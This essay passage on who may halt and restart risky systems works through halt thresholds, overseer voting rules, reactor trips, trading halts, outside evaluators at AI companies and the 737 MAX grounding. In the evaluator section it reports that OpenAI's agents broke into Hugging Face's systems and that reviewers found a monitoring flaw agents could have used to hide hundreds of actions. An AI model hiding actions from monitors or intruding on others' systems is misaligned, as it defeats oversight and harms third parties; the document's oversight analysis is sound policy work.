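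They also accept that a hostile government could capture such a committee and use it to suppress inconvenient work. Their safeguards are a narrow scope, published reasons and independent appeals. But the scope is wider than it first appears. The paper says that the veto would apply to transfer and deployment but not to publication, yet its sample grant condition requires committee review before publication.

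The biggest weakness may be the default rule for grants, which lets the university accept the money if the committee reaches no decision within 30 days. The FDA's 30-day rule for applications to test a new drug works the same way, but the FDA has a permanent staff to read them. A university that wanted a grant could let the 30 days pass without a meeting of its volunteer committee. Requiring approval, as ethics boards do, would prevent this, but it would also let the committee block research by doing nothing. As a compromise, the grant could stay on hold until the committee took a recorded vote, and an outside body could step in if it never did.

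### Monitoring in place of consent

Some critics think asking for consent is the wrong approach for most decisions. Palmer (2026), in *The red flag for AI?*, compares human review of AI output to Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards (55 metres) ahead of a self-propelled vehicle, so the vehicle could go no faster than the man. Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, would instead test AI systems before use, monitor them as they run, fit circuit breakers that halt a misbehaving system, and give people a quick way to contest and correct a decision. A different AI model could do much of the reviewing.

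The experiments support much of this. If human reviewers miss most planted errors, an organisation that drops the reviewers and spends the money on monitoring may end up both safer and faster. The traffic light in the trial by Qazi and colleagues is a modest example of review by other models, although a physician still made the diagnosis. Monitoring also suits automated systems because they typically fail by repeating one mistake many times. Someone monitoring ten thousand cases can see a pattern that a reviewer looking at a single case may miss.

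Correcting a decision afterwards works only if the harm can be undone. A bank can correct a wrongly refused payment the next day, but nobody can undo a missile strike or a night in a cell. The Global Privacy Assembly, an association of data-protection authorities, doubts that oversight means much if people can object only after they have suffered the effects. Palmer quotes the Assembly and disagrees with it, but accepts part of this objection. For a small class of serious decisions, Palmer would keep a human who can hear the person affected and change the outcome.

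Even with fast correction, someone must have the authority to set the level at which a circuit breaker trips, and someone must be able to switch the system off when the breaker misses a problem.

Consent is worth requiring when the harm would be severe and irreversible and the decisions are few enough for a person to examine each one properly. Drug trials and weapons contracts meet both conditions, but the payments an AI agent makes usually do not. An organisation that relies on a human veto can test it as the researchers did, by slipping in some recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer refuses.

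## How much evidence a halt needs and how many people must agree

An organisation can plant wrong recommendations to measure how often a reviewer catches a real problem. It still has to decide how sure she must be before she stops something, and whether she can do it alone. Simple arithmetic helps with both decisions, even if the inputs are guesses. It also explains how two honest people with the same evidence can disagree about whether to halt.

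### The threshold for a halt

Suppose an alarm sounds at a plant, and the supervisor thinks the danger is real with probability p. If she keeps the plant running and the danger is real, the accident causes a loss L that a halt would have averted. (L is what remains after subtracting the cost of the halt itself.) If she halts the plant and the danger is not real, the needless halt costs C. The expected loss from running is p × L, and the expected loss from halting is (1 − p) × C. She should therefore halt when

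p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + L).

Suppose a needless halt costs $10 million (C) and a necessary one averts a loss of $990 million (L). The threshold for halting is then 10/1,000, or a 1% chance that the halt is necessary. A supervisor who follows this rule will usually stop the plant needlessly. When the chance is exactly 1%, 99 of every 100 halts are needless, and together they cost $990 million, as much as the one necessary halt averts.

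Under the formula, waiting until danger is more likely than not makes sense only if a needless halt does as much harm as the accident, and waiting for 95% certainty makes sense only if the halt does 19 times as much harm. Requiring direct proof, as NRC officials thought they had to at Davis-Besse, in effect treats a few weeks of lost electricity as worse than a damaged reactor core.

The threshold also depends on who bears the losses. Suppose the firm that owns the plant bears the whole cost of a needless halt but only a tenth of the loss from an accident, because the neighbours suffer most of it and bankruptcy limits what they can recover. The firm then weighs a needless halt at 10 against an accident at 99, and waits to halt until the probability of an accident reaches 10/109, or about 9.2%. If the evidence indicates a 5% chance of disaster, the public would want the plant to stop, but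 the firm would keep it running even if it interpreted the evidence correctly.

Officials can also be too cautious. One who would take the full blame for an accident but feels only a tenth of the cost of a shutdown would halt at a threshold of about 0.1%. Other officials behave more like the firm, as the NRC's Inspector General thought they had at Davis-Besse. Whoever gives someone the authority to halt therefore also chooses a threshold, usually without writing it down.

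A halt that does less harm needs less evidence to justify it. If a one-day stop for an inspection causes a loss of 1 instead of 10, it is worth ordering when the chance of danger is about 0.1%, provided that the inspection would find the danger. When evidence is thin, ordering such a stop is better than arguing over whether the evidence justifies a long shutdown.

The formula is less helpful when the possible loss is enormous. If that loss is 10 million and a needless halt still means a loss of 10, the threshold is one in a million, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. Almost any worry would then seem to justify a halt. Frequent false alarms also make people stop taking alarms seriously, a harm that is easy to leave out of C. In such cases it makes more sense to argue about which halts or tests would reveal the most with little disruption than about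 the exact value of p.

### One overseer or several

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares two ways of organising fallible people who judge projects. In a "polyarchy", any one person can approve a project, so another person may still approve a project that the first rejected. In a "hierarchy", a project needs approval at every level.

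If two people each independently approve a project with probability f, a hierarchy, which needs both approvals, accepts it with probability f². A polyarchy, which needs only one, accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − f)². Suppose each person approves good projects 80% of the time and bad ones 5% of the time. The hierarchy then accepts 64% of the good projects and 0.25% of the bad ones, while the polyarchy accepts 96% and 9.75%. A polyarchy works better when good projects are common or when missing a good project is worse than accepting a bad one.

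The same reasoning applies to halts, though it is easy to get backwards. If any one overseer may halt a plant, the overseers act as a polyarchy when deciding to halt it, but as a hierarchy when deciding to keep it running, because that needs everyone's consent.

Suppose three independent overseers each detect a real danger 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. Requiring two of them to agree makes them a committee rather than a polyarchy or a hierarchy, and Sah and Stiglitz analysed committees in a later paper. The last two columns of the table apply the earlier costs, 10 for a needless halt and 990 for a missed danger, to 1,000 occasions when the overseers check the plant.

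| Rule | Real dangers detected | False halts when safe | Expected loss if 1 check in 1,000 involves real danger | Expected loss if 50 in 1,000 do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer alone | 80% | 5% | 698 | 10,375 |
| Any one of three may halt | 99.2% | 14.3% | 1,433 | 1,751 |
| Two of three must agree | 89.6% | 0.7% | 175 | 5,217 |
| All three must agree | 51.2% | 0.01% | 484 | 24,157 |

The detection figures come from multiplying probabilities. All three miss a danger with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, so at least one detects it 99.2% of the time. All three detect it with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%. Exactly two detect it 38.4% of the time, so two or more detect it 89.6% of the time.

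When real danger is rare, requiring two of the three people to agree works best, because letting any one of them halt the plant produces too many false stops. Once more than about 1.4% of checks involve real danger, letting any one person halt it becomes the better rule, and its advantage is large when danger is common. Requiring all three to agree is best only if real danger occurs in fewer than about one check in 5,300. Both thresholds depend on the losses assumed for each kind of error. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires unanimity because a false positive would be so bad.

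The table is consistent with the 1% threshold. If one check in 1,000 involves real danger and one overseer raises an alarm, the probability of danger rises to about 1.6%, which seems enough for a halt. But if the other two overseers have checked and seen nothing, it falls to about 0.07%. If two raise the alarm and the third does not, it is about 5%. A colleague's silence is evidence of safety only if they have checked, so a second opinion can be worth waiting for if the danger allows time.

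### Shared information and shared pressure

These results assume that the overseers make their mistakes independently, and real overseers often don't. They may read the same gauge, use the same consultant's report or rely on figures from the company they are checking.

Suppose that half the time all three overseers adopt the verdict of one shared report, which is as accurate as any one of them. If two must agree to halt, the rate of false halts roughly quadruples, from 0.7% to 2.9%, and detection falls from 89.6% to 84.8%. If they always adopt the report's verdict, all three rules perform exactly like a single overseer.

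Pressure can have a similar effect even if everyone has separate information. If a confident manager is in the room on one occasion in four and nobody contradicts him, each overseer now detects 60% of dangers on average. Three independent people who each detected 60% would together catch 93.6% if any one of them could halt the plant. These three catch only 74.4%, because the manager silences them all on the same occasions. Something like this happened at Chevron's Richmond refinery, where uneasy workers deferred to the managers present.

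Adding more overseers of the same kind does little about this, and can make things worse if each assumes that somebody else will act, as the passengers at Davis station may have done. It helps more to give overseers different instruments and employers, and a way to record their opinions before they hear anyone else's.

### When one side has the information

The overseers in the last example are in the same position and differ only in luck, but a firm usually knows far more than its regulator. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) modelled this imbalance and popularised the distinction between formal and real authority that Yoshida's conduct at Fukushima illustrates.

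Their model has a principal with the right to decide and an agent who can recommend. Each tries to find out which of several projects is best and may fail. An informed principal picks the project she prefers. If only the agent is informed, the principal follows his recommendation, so he has real authority although she keeps the formal right to overrule him. If neither is informed, they do nothing, because a project chosen blindly could be disastrous.

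In this example, the regulator is the principal and the firm is the agent. We assume that the regulator is informed 20% of the time and the firm 90%, independently of each other.

| Who is informed | Share of cases | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator, whether or not the firm is | 20% | The regulator decides on its own knowledge |
| Only the firm | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | The regulator follows the firm |
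| Neither | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% | The outcome depends on the default |

If a statute gave this regulator complete authority to order a halt, the regulator would have the right to decide, but the statute would mislead readers about who usually makes the decision.

In the model, the interests of the two sides partly agree. Otherwise the regulator would have no reason to follow the firm. The two thresholds derived earlier illustrate this. Below a 1% chance of disaster, the firm and the public both want the plant to run, and above 9.2% both want it to stop. They disagree only in between. Following the firm's advice is sensible if most cases fall outside that range, but the public needs a regulator for the cases inside it.

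In the remaining 8% of cases, nobody knows enough to decide, so the default applies, as it does when a veto holder fails to respond. For a reactor that is already running, the default is normally to keep it running.

One remedy is to inform the regulator better. If it were informed 50% of the time instead of 20%, it would decide on its own knowledge in half of all cases and follow the firm in 45%. But Aghion and Tirole point out that better supervision can weaken an agent's initiative, because an agent who expects the principal to overrule him has less reason to gather information. If the firm responded by investigating less and was informed only 60% of the time, neither side would be informed in 20% of cases, up from 8%. A firm that fears a halt may prefer not to look for the evidence that would justify one. Regulators therefore need to require tests as well as read the results.

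### Automatic trips in nuclear reactors

People can avoid some of these problems by choosing the trigger in advance and letting a machine apply it. In a nuclear reactor, for example, the protection system inserts control rods into the core when a measurement such as pressure or neutron flux passes a set limit. The rods stop the chain reaction within seconds.

In a common design, four separate channels measure the same quantity and any two can trip the reactor, so a single faulty channel can neither cause a needless trip nor prevent a necessary one. Technicians can also take one channel out of service for testing, and any two of the remaining three can still trip the reactor. If the channels were only as reliable as the three overseers in the earlier example, a two-out-of-four vote would detect 97.3% of dangers and cause false halts 1.4% of the time. Sensors are far more reliable, and if each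 fails to respond one time in 100, independently of the others, the vote misses a real danger about four times in a million.

That figure depends mostly on the channels failing independently. Engineers try to ensure this by keeping the channels physically apart, giving them separate power supplies and tripping the reactor on several different measurements. These measures can't rule out a shared fault in the equipment that carries out the trip. In February 1983, an automatic signal ordered a trip at the Salem plant in New Jersey, but both of the breakers that should have cut power to the control rods stayed closed. They had the same type of trip mechanism, and poor maintenance had left both sticking. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about half a minute later. The NRC afterwards required plants to install backup equipment of a different kind from the existing trip system.

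### Trading halts in stock markets

American stock markets have a simpler trigger, because everyone can see the same number. If the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall closes the markets for the rest of the day. From 3:25 p.m., only the 20% halt applies.

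The scale follows the logic of the threshold formula, since a longer halt disrupts more and needs a larger fall to justify it. Trading halted at the 7% level four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and on three of those days the index still ended more than 7% down. The halts were supposed to give traders time to think, not to hold prices up, so these falls don't show that they failed, but it is hard to tell how much the extra time helped.

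A publicly known trigger can also change the behaviour it responds to. In January 2016 China introduced trading halts at 5% and 7%. Traders who feared being trapped by a halt had a reason to sell before it came, and the two levels were so close that a market reopening after the first halt could hit the second within minutes. On January 7 the exchanges closed for the day less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the scheme that day, after four trading days.

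People can adjust their behavior to a trigger in any field where they gain from staying just below it. For example, where the trigger is set might affect how a firm reports a leak, even though it doesn't affect the pressure in a reactor.

### Who sets and changes the numbers

Fixing a trigger in advance moves the authority to whoever chooses the number. An American reactor's trip limits are part of the technical specifications in its licence, so a company has to ask the NRC to loosen one. Operators can still trip the reactor by hand before it reaches a limit. Stock exchanges propose the levels that halt trading, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, approves them. In both cases, someone who would gain from a looser limit can argue for it but can't adopt it alone, and the argument takes place before the emergency.

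The thresholds for a halt need revising even if nobody is trying to weaken them. The first American trading halts, introduced after the crash of 1987, took effect when the Dow Jones index fell by a fixed number of points. As share prices rose, that number became a smaller percentage of the index. When the halts closed the market in October 1997, prices had fallen by only about 7%. The exchanges then switched to percentages starting at 10%, which was too high to stop trading in the flash crash of May 2010, when prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The present levels took effect in 2013.

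A drafter should also settle who may switch a trigger off, because a limit that only a regulator can change offers little protection if a shift supervisor can disconnect the trigger. At Chernobyl in 1986, the crew had blocked the automatic reactor shutdown that would have occurred when the turbine stopped, so that they could repeat a test if the first attempt failed.

AI developers have set their own triggers, but these require far more judgement than a pressure reading. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risk that AI will speed up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, and no measurement could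 settle whether they had. When a trigger depends on interpretation, choosing who interprets it matters as much as choosing the number. This will also apply to triggers written into law, such as those in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies should let outside evaluators work inside them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". In Aghion and Tirole's model, such access would raise the chance that someone other than the firm is informed. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can watch models during training, follow the company's decisions about those models and talk directly to employees.

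The access that evaluators received by the end of the year varied a great deal.

| Evaluator | Access | What the company can keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Narrowly defined confidential material, though METR may publicly question the redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
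| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the broadest. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR staff have company hardware and office space but cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the risk of biological and chemical weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and rules out evaluators who own shares in the company. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, as OpenAI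 does.

OpenAI announced its arrangements with the safety research groups METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce in November. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

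Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access it requests. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace.

The limits on whom assessors can talk to may matter most. Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees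 "help you find your blind spots", she says. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with others and that it expects the arrangements to deepen. Some initial caution is understandable because there are no agreed standards for such work yet. But the restriction also makes assessors less independent in the statistical sense, because a company that chooses whom they interview can give them all the same blind spot.

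By early December, the limits were already affecting the work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI had narrowed the project and that researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might not be able to reach a definite finding.

### Redactions, delays and the power to halt

Companies have a fair case for some redactions. A report that explains how to defeat a safeguard could help an attacker, and a report on how a company speeds up its research could help its rivals speed up theirs. But redactions may also leave outsiders with a conclusion and without the evidence they need to judge it.

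METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic shows how much evidence redaction can remove from a published assessment. In this project, which began before the embedded team and is separate from it, METR examined internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

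Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. He may well be right, but the redactions would be less of a problem if a public official could read the full version, since an official deciding on a halt needs the evidence more than newspaper readers do.

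The right to disclose that a redaction exists is worth having. METR had it in this case but not in an earlier pilot at OpenAI. In that pilot, between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received only a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently reveal where OpenAI had made cuts. OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed the flaws in its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

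The newer agreements are better on this point because they let both Apollo Research and Transluce explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

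OpenAI can also ask for delays. Its September principles for outside assessors included time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provide for disclosure periods. Such delays are normal for security flaws, because publishing first would help attackers. They make less sense for a finding that a model in training is dangerous, because the public might learn of the danger only after the training had finished.

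More access will not help much if evaluators lack the time to use it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Evaluators who use similar AI models to read the evidence might also make similar mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seemed.

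The announced terms don't appear to let an evaluator order anything, including a test, a repair or a halt. Anthropic describes the job as assessing, verifying and reporting, and keeps responsibility for safety. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can complain to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

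Evaluators are therefore much like a drug trial's data monitoring committee, except that no equivalent of the FDA backs them. An AI company that ignored them would risk embarrassment, and perhaps a change in the law. Perez proposes giving evaluators and supervising authorities a legally enforceable right to the evidence on which a halt would rest. If the authorities could also order the halt, the evaluators would not need that power, and a company could no longer decide how much the authorities knew.

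## Deciding when operation may resume and who answers for mistakes

Ending a halt usually requires more evidence than was needed to impose it. An inspector can close a plant because a pressure gauge reads too high, but before the plant reopens, somebody has to find the cause, judge whether the repair is adequate and take responsibility for the restart. If the law specifies only who may halt operation, the decision to restart may fall to whoever controls the plant, or to an official who keeps it shut because nobody will blame her for caution. The law therefore also needs to specify who may authorize a restart. Aviation has worked this out more fully than most fields, and the Boeing 737 MAX is its best-known case.

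### Two crashes in five months

On October 29, 2018, a 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases, software called MCAS kept pushing the nose down. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings.

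The Lion Air aircraft had shown the same fault the day before. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) recounts how a third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew which switches would cut the power to the moving part of the tail. After landing, the captain logged several warnings but not the use of the switches, so the next crew did not know what had saved the aircraft.

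After the first crash, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issued an order that reminded pilots how to handle the symptoms but did not mention MCAS. In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a software fix, a MAX fleet expected to reach 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years. They expected a fix by July 2019, and the FAA let the aircraft fly in the meantime.

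The short-term risk would have looked much smaller. Fifteen crashes in 30 years is one every two years, and fewer than 400 of the 4,800 aircraft were in service, so the chance of a crash in the seven months before the fix comes to roughly 2%. But the estimate assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would react correctly. If one in ten failed to, the chance of a crash would be more than 20%. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond, which the pilot called "catastrophic", and the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

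### Three regulators in three days

China's regulator grounded the MAX on March 11, the day after the second crash. The European Union's aviation safety agency followed on the evening of March 12, while the causes of even the first crash were still under investigation (EASA, 2019).

That same evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said its review of the data gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next morning Boeing asked the FAA's safety chief, Ali Bahrami, to join an urgent call. Boeing presented the two flight paths laid over each other and reported that a part from the wreckage showed the wing flaps had been retracted, as they must be for MCAS to work. Bahrami walked to Elwell's office and told him they needed to ground the fleet.

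The decision to ground the 737 MAX was legally Elwell's. He signed the FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), under a statute that lets the head of the FAA issue immediately effective orders in an emergency. *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes* (Reints, 2019) reported the decision as the President's, and Business Jet Traveler carried Boeing's statement that the company had recommended the grounding. The order cites "some similarities" between the crashes and the possibility of a shared cause, without identifying one. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights, and airlines could get permits to move empty ones for storage or repair.

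According to Airliner Watch (2023), the Transportation Department's inspector general found that some FAA engineers had suggested grounding the 737 Max before the agency acted, and that one had drafted an analysis putting the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard. Managers never reviewed the draft because it lacked detailed flight data. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* gives a more favorable account of the same review, in which officials waited for better data and did not override internal recommendations. Both accounts can be true if the engineers' suggestion never became a formal recommendation.

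The wait turned out to do no harm. But US airlines had only 74 of the aircraft, and suspending them for two days would have cost little if the data had then pointed to a different cause. An official can take that view only if she expects that she could lift the order quickly. If she thinks any grounding will last for months, she has a reason to demand more evidence before ordering one. A clear process for resuming operation can therefore also make people more willing to halt it.

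### Certification work delegated to Boeing

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to employees of the manufacturer. The committee found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft.

The Boeing employees who did this work were supposed to represent the FAA. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design. At least four knew about the ten-second test, and none appears to have told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure". Boeing also had a financial reason to play MCAS down, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model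 to the MAX.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its language is harsh, but the inspector general's findings were similar. According to HSToday's summary, the FAA and Boeing followed the established process, but gaps in the FAA's guidance led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. The MAX complied with the rules as the FAA understood them. The failure was in how authority was divided. The FAA had the formal right to approve the aircraft, but Boeing had much of the real authority because it decided what to tell the FAA.

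Delegation can be reasonable, and regulators around the world use it because manufacturers know their products best and regulators have limited staff. But the body that decides on a restart may then share responsibility for the original mistake, as the FAA did.

### The conditions for the MAX's return

The grounding order had no end date. It was to last until the FAA decided the prohibition was no longer necessary to address an emergency, and the FAA made that decision 20 months later.

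| Date | Decision | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| March 11, 2019 | Ground the MAX in China | China's aviation regulator |
| March 12, 2019 | Suspend MAX flights in Europe | EASA |
| March 13, 2019 | Ground the MAX in the United States | FAA's acting administrator |
| November 17, 2020 | Approve the changed design | FAA |
| November 18, 2020 | Issue the conditions for return and lift the grounding order | FAA |
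| From November 2020 | Modify and test each existing US aircraft, and train its pilots | Airlines, with FAA approval of the training |
| January 2021 | Set separate conditions for Europe | EASA |

The three American decisions of November 2020 had different purposes. The design approval defined a safe MAX. The airworthiness directive, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), then made it illegal to fly an existing American MAX that did not match that design. The FAA could lift the emergency order for those aircraft only once the directive was in force, as it explained in the notice of rescission, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020). A standing rule thus replaced the halt without leaving a period in which neither applied.

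Under the directive, airlines had to install software that compares the readings from both sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. MCAS can now act only once each time the sensors detect a high angle, and the pilot can always overpower it with the control column. Airlines also had to separate some wiring, test the sensors and test-fly each aircraft.

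The advisory board on the MAX's return to service included specialists from the Air Force and NASA, along with FAA experts who had played no part in the original certification. The FAA had to satisfy the board on every point its members considered essential before the plane could return. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and the European Union joined the FAA in testing the new procedures with airline pilots, and the regulators jointly concluded that pilots needed the simulator training Boeing had worked to avoid.

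The public also submitted about 230 comments. Families of people killed in the Ethiopian crash objected to the basic design of MCAS. The FAA answered that the aircraft met its standards whether MCAS was working or switched off. The comments and the joint trials changed only the wording of two pilot checklists, so consultation on this scale may do more to make the regulator explain its decisions than to change them.

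When flights resumed, the FAA took back some of the authority it had delegated. ch-aviation reported that the FAA would itself issue the airworthiness certificate for every MAX built since the grounding. EASA (2020) declined to adopt the American directive and proposed its own, which added coloured caps to certain circuit breakers to help pilots find them and silence a false stall warning. A second regulator with its own power to refuse is a useful check when the first has made a mistake.

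The grounding also revealed faults unrelated to the crashes. The wiring, for example, violated the FAA's separation rules, though the danger was remote. It made sense to fix this while the aircraft were on the ground. But if the authority that approves a restart can keep adding conditions, it can prolong a halt indefinitely for reasons that would never have justified starting it. It would be fairer to require the authority to list its conditions early and give a reason for each one it adds later.

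Operation can resume sooner when the problem is narrower. After a panel blew out of a 737-9 over Portland, Oregon, in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft within hours. Within weeks, the agency announced an inspection procedure, and each aircraft could fly again once it passed. Perez finds a similar structure in the staged restoration of Claude Fable 5.

### The 787's batteries

The Boeing 787 was the last new aircraft type the FAA grounded before the 737 MAX, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). In January 2013 a lithium battery caught fire on a 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, smoke from another battery forced a 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan, and the FAA grounded the U.S. fleet the same day.

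The FAA approved a modification in April, long before investigators had finished. Boeing put more insulation between the battery's cells, enclosed the battery in a steel box and added a pipe to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The US accident investigators published their report on the Boston fire in November 2014. They traced the fire to a short circuit inside one cell and, according to the House committee, criticised inadequate testing and lax FAA oversight.

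Letting the 787 fly before the investigation ended was defensible, because a box that contains a battery fire works whatever the cause. In January 2014 a battery cell failed in a 787 parked near Tokyo, and the new box contained the damage. One incident proves little, but this was the kind of failure the box was designed for. The limits on MCAS follow a similar principle, since the pilot can now overcome the software whatever activates it. A regulator can let operation resume without a full explanation if the modification protects people under every plausible one, but should wait for supporting evidence if the repair depends on a particular theory of the cause.

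### The parked train at Lac-Mégantic

A halted system can still be dangerous. On the evening of July 5, 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles (11 km) from the town of Lac-Mégantic. He set seven hand brakes, on the five locomotives and two other cars, and left one locomotive running, which kept up the pressure in the air brakes. The rules required the hand brakes to hold the train on their own, but he tested them with the locomotive air brakes still on, so the test couldn't show whether they would. Canada's Transportation Safety Board later calculated that the train needed at least 17 hand brakes.

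After he left, the running locomotive caught fire. Firefighters put the fire out and shut the engine down, following the railway's instructions. The railway sent a track foreman, who had no background in operating locomotives. He and the firefighters discussed the train with the traffic controller and then went home. With no engine running, the air brakes slowly lost pressure. Shortly before one in the morning, the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles per hour (105 km/h) and derailed in the centre of the town, where the burning oil killed 47 people.

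The firefighters were justified in shutting down the burning locomotive's engine. But the engine was also helping to hold the train in place, much as pumps cool a chemical reactor, and nobody at the scene was responsible for checking what else would stop working without it. The controller could have sent for someone qualified, but he seems to have believed the train was secure.

Regulators responded within weeks. On July 23, Transport Canada ordered railways to run trains carrying dangerous goods in tank cars with at least two crew members and not to leave those trains unattended on a main track. In August, the US Federal Railroad Administration required crews on trains carrying certain hazardous materials to tell the dispatcher how many hand brakes they had set, and required the dispatcher to record the number. It also required a qualified employee to inspect any such train after emergency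 responders had worked on it and before the railway left it unattended again. This inspection rule closes the gap at Nantes most directly because it makes a qualified employee responsible for the train after someone else has intervened. A chart of halting authority should likewise name who looks after the halted system until it restarts.

### Who pays for each kind of mistake

A needless halt does immediate harm, usually to a company with lawyers. Failing to order a necessary halt may harm no one for years, and when an accident does happen, the people hurt may never learn that anyone considered a halt. An official who hears only from the company will probably order too few halts. After a disaster the pressure reverses, and the official may be afraid to let anything restart.

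Appeals mostly serve to correct needless halts. Anyone with a substantial interest in the MAX order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it, and a court blocked the first Gulf drilling moratorium. People who want a halt have much weaker rights. Under a nuclear rule, 10 CFR 2.206, anyone may ask the NRC to suspend a plant's licence, and its staff must either start proceedings or give written reasons for refusing, but the person who asked cannot appeal to the commissioners. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about whether the US drug regulator had to act against drugs used in executions, the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law.

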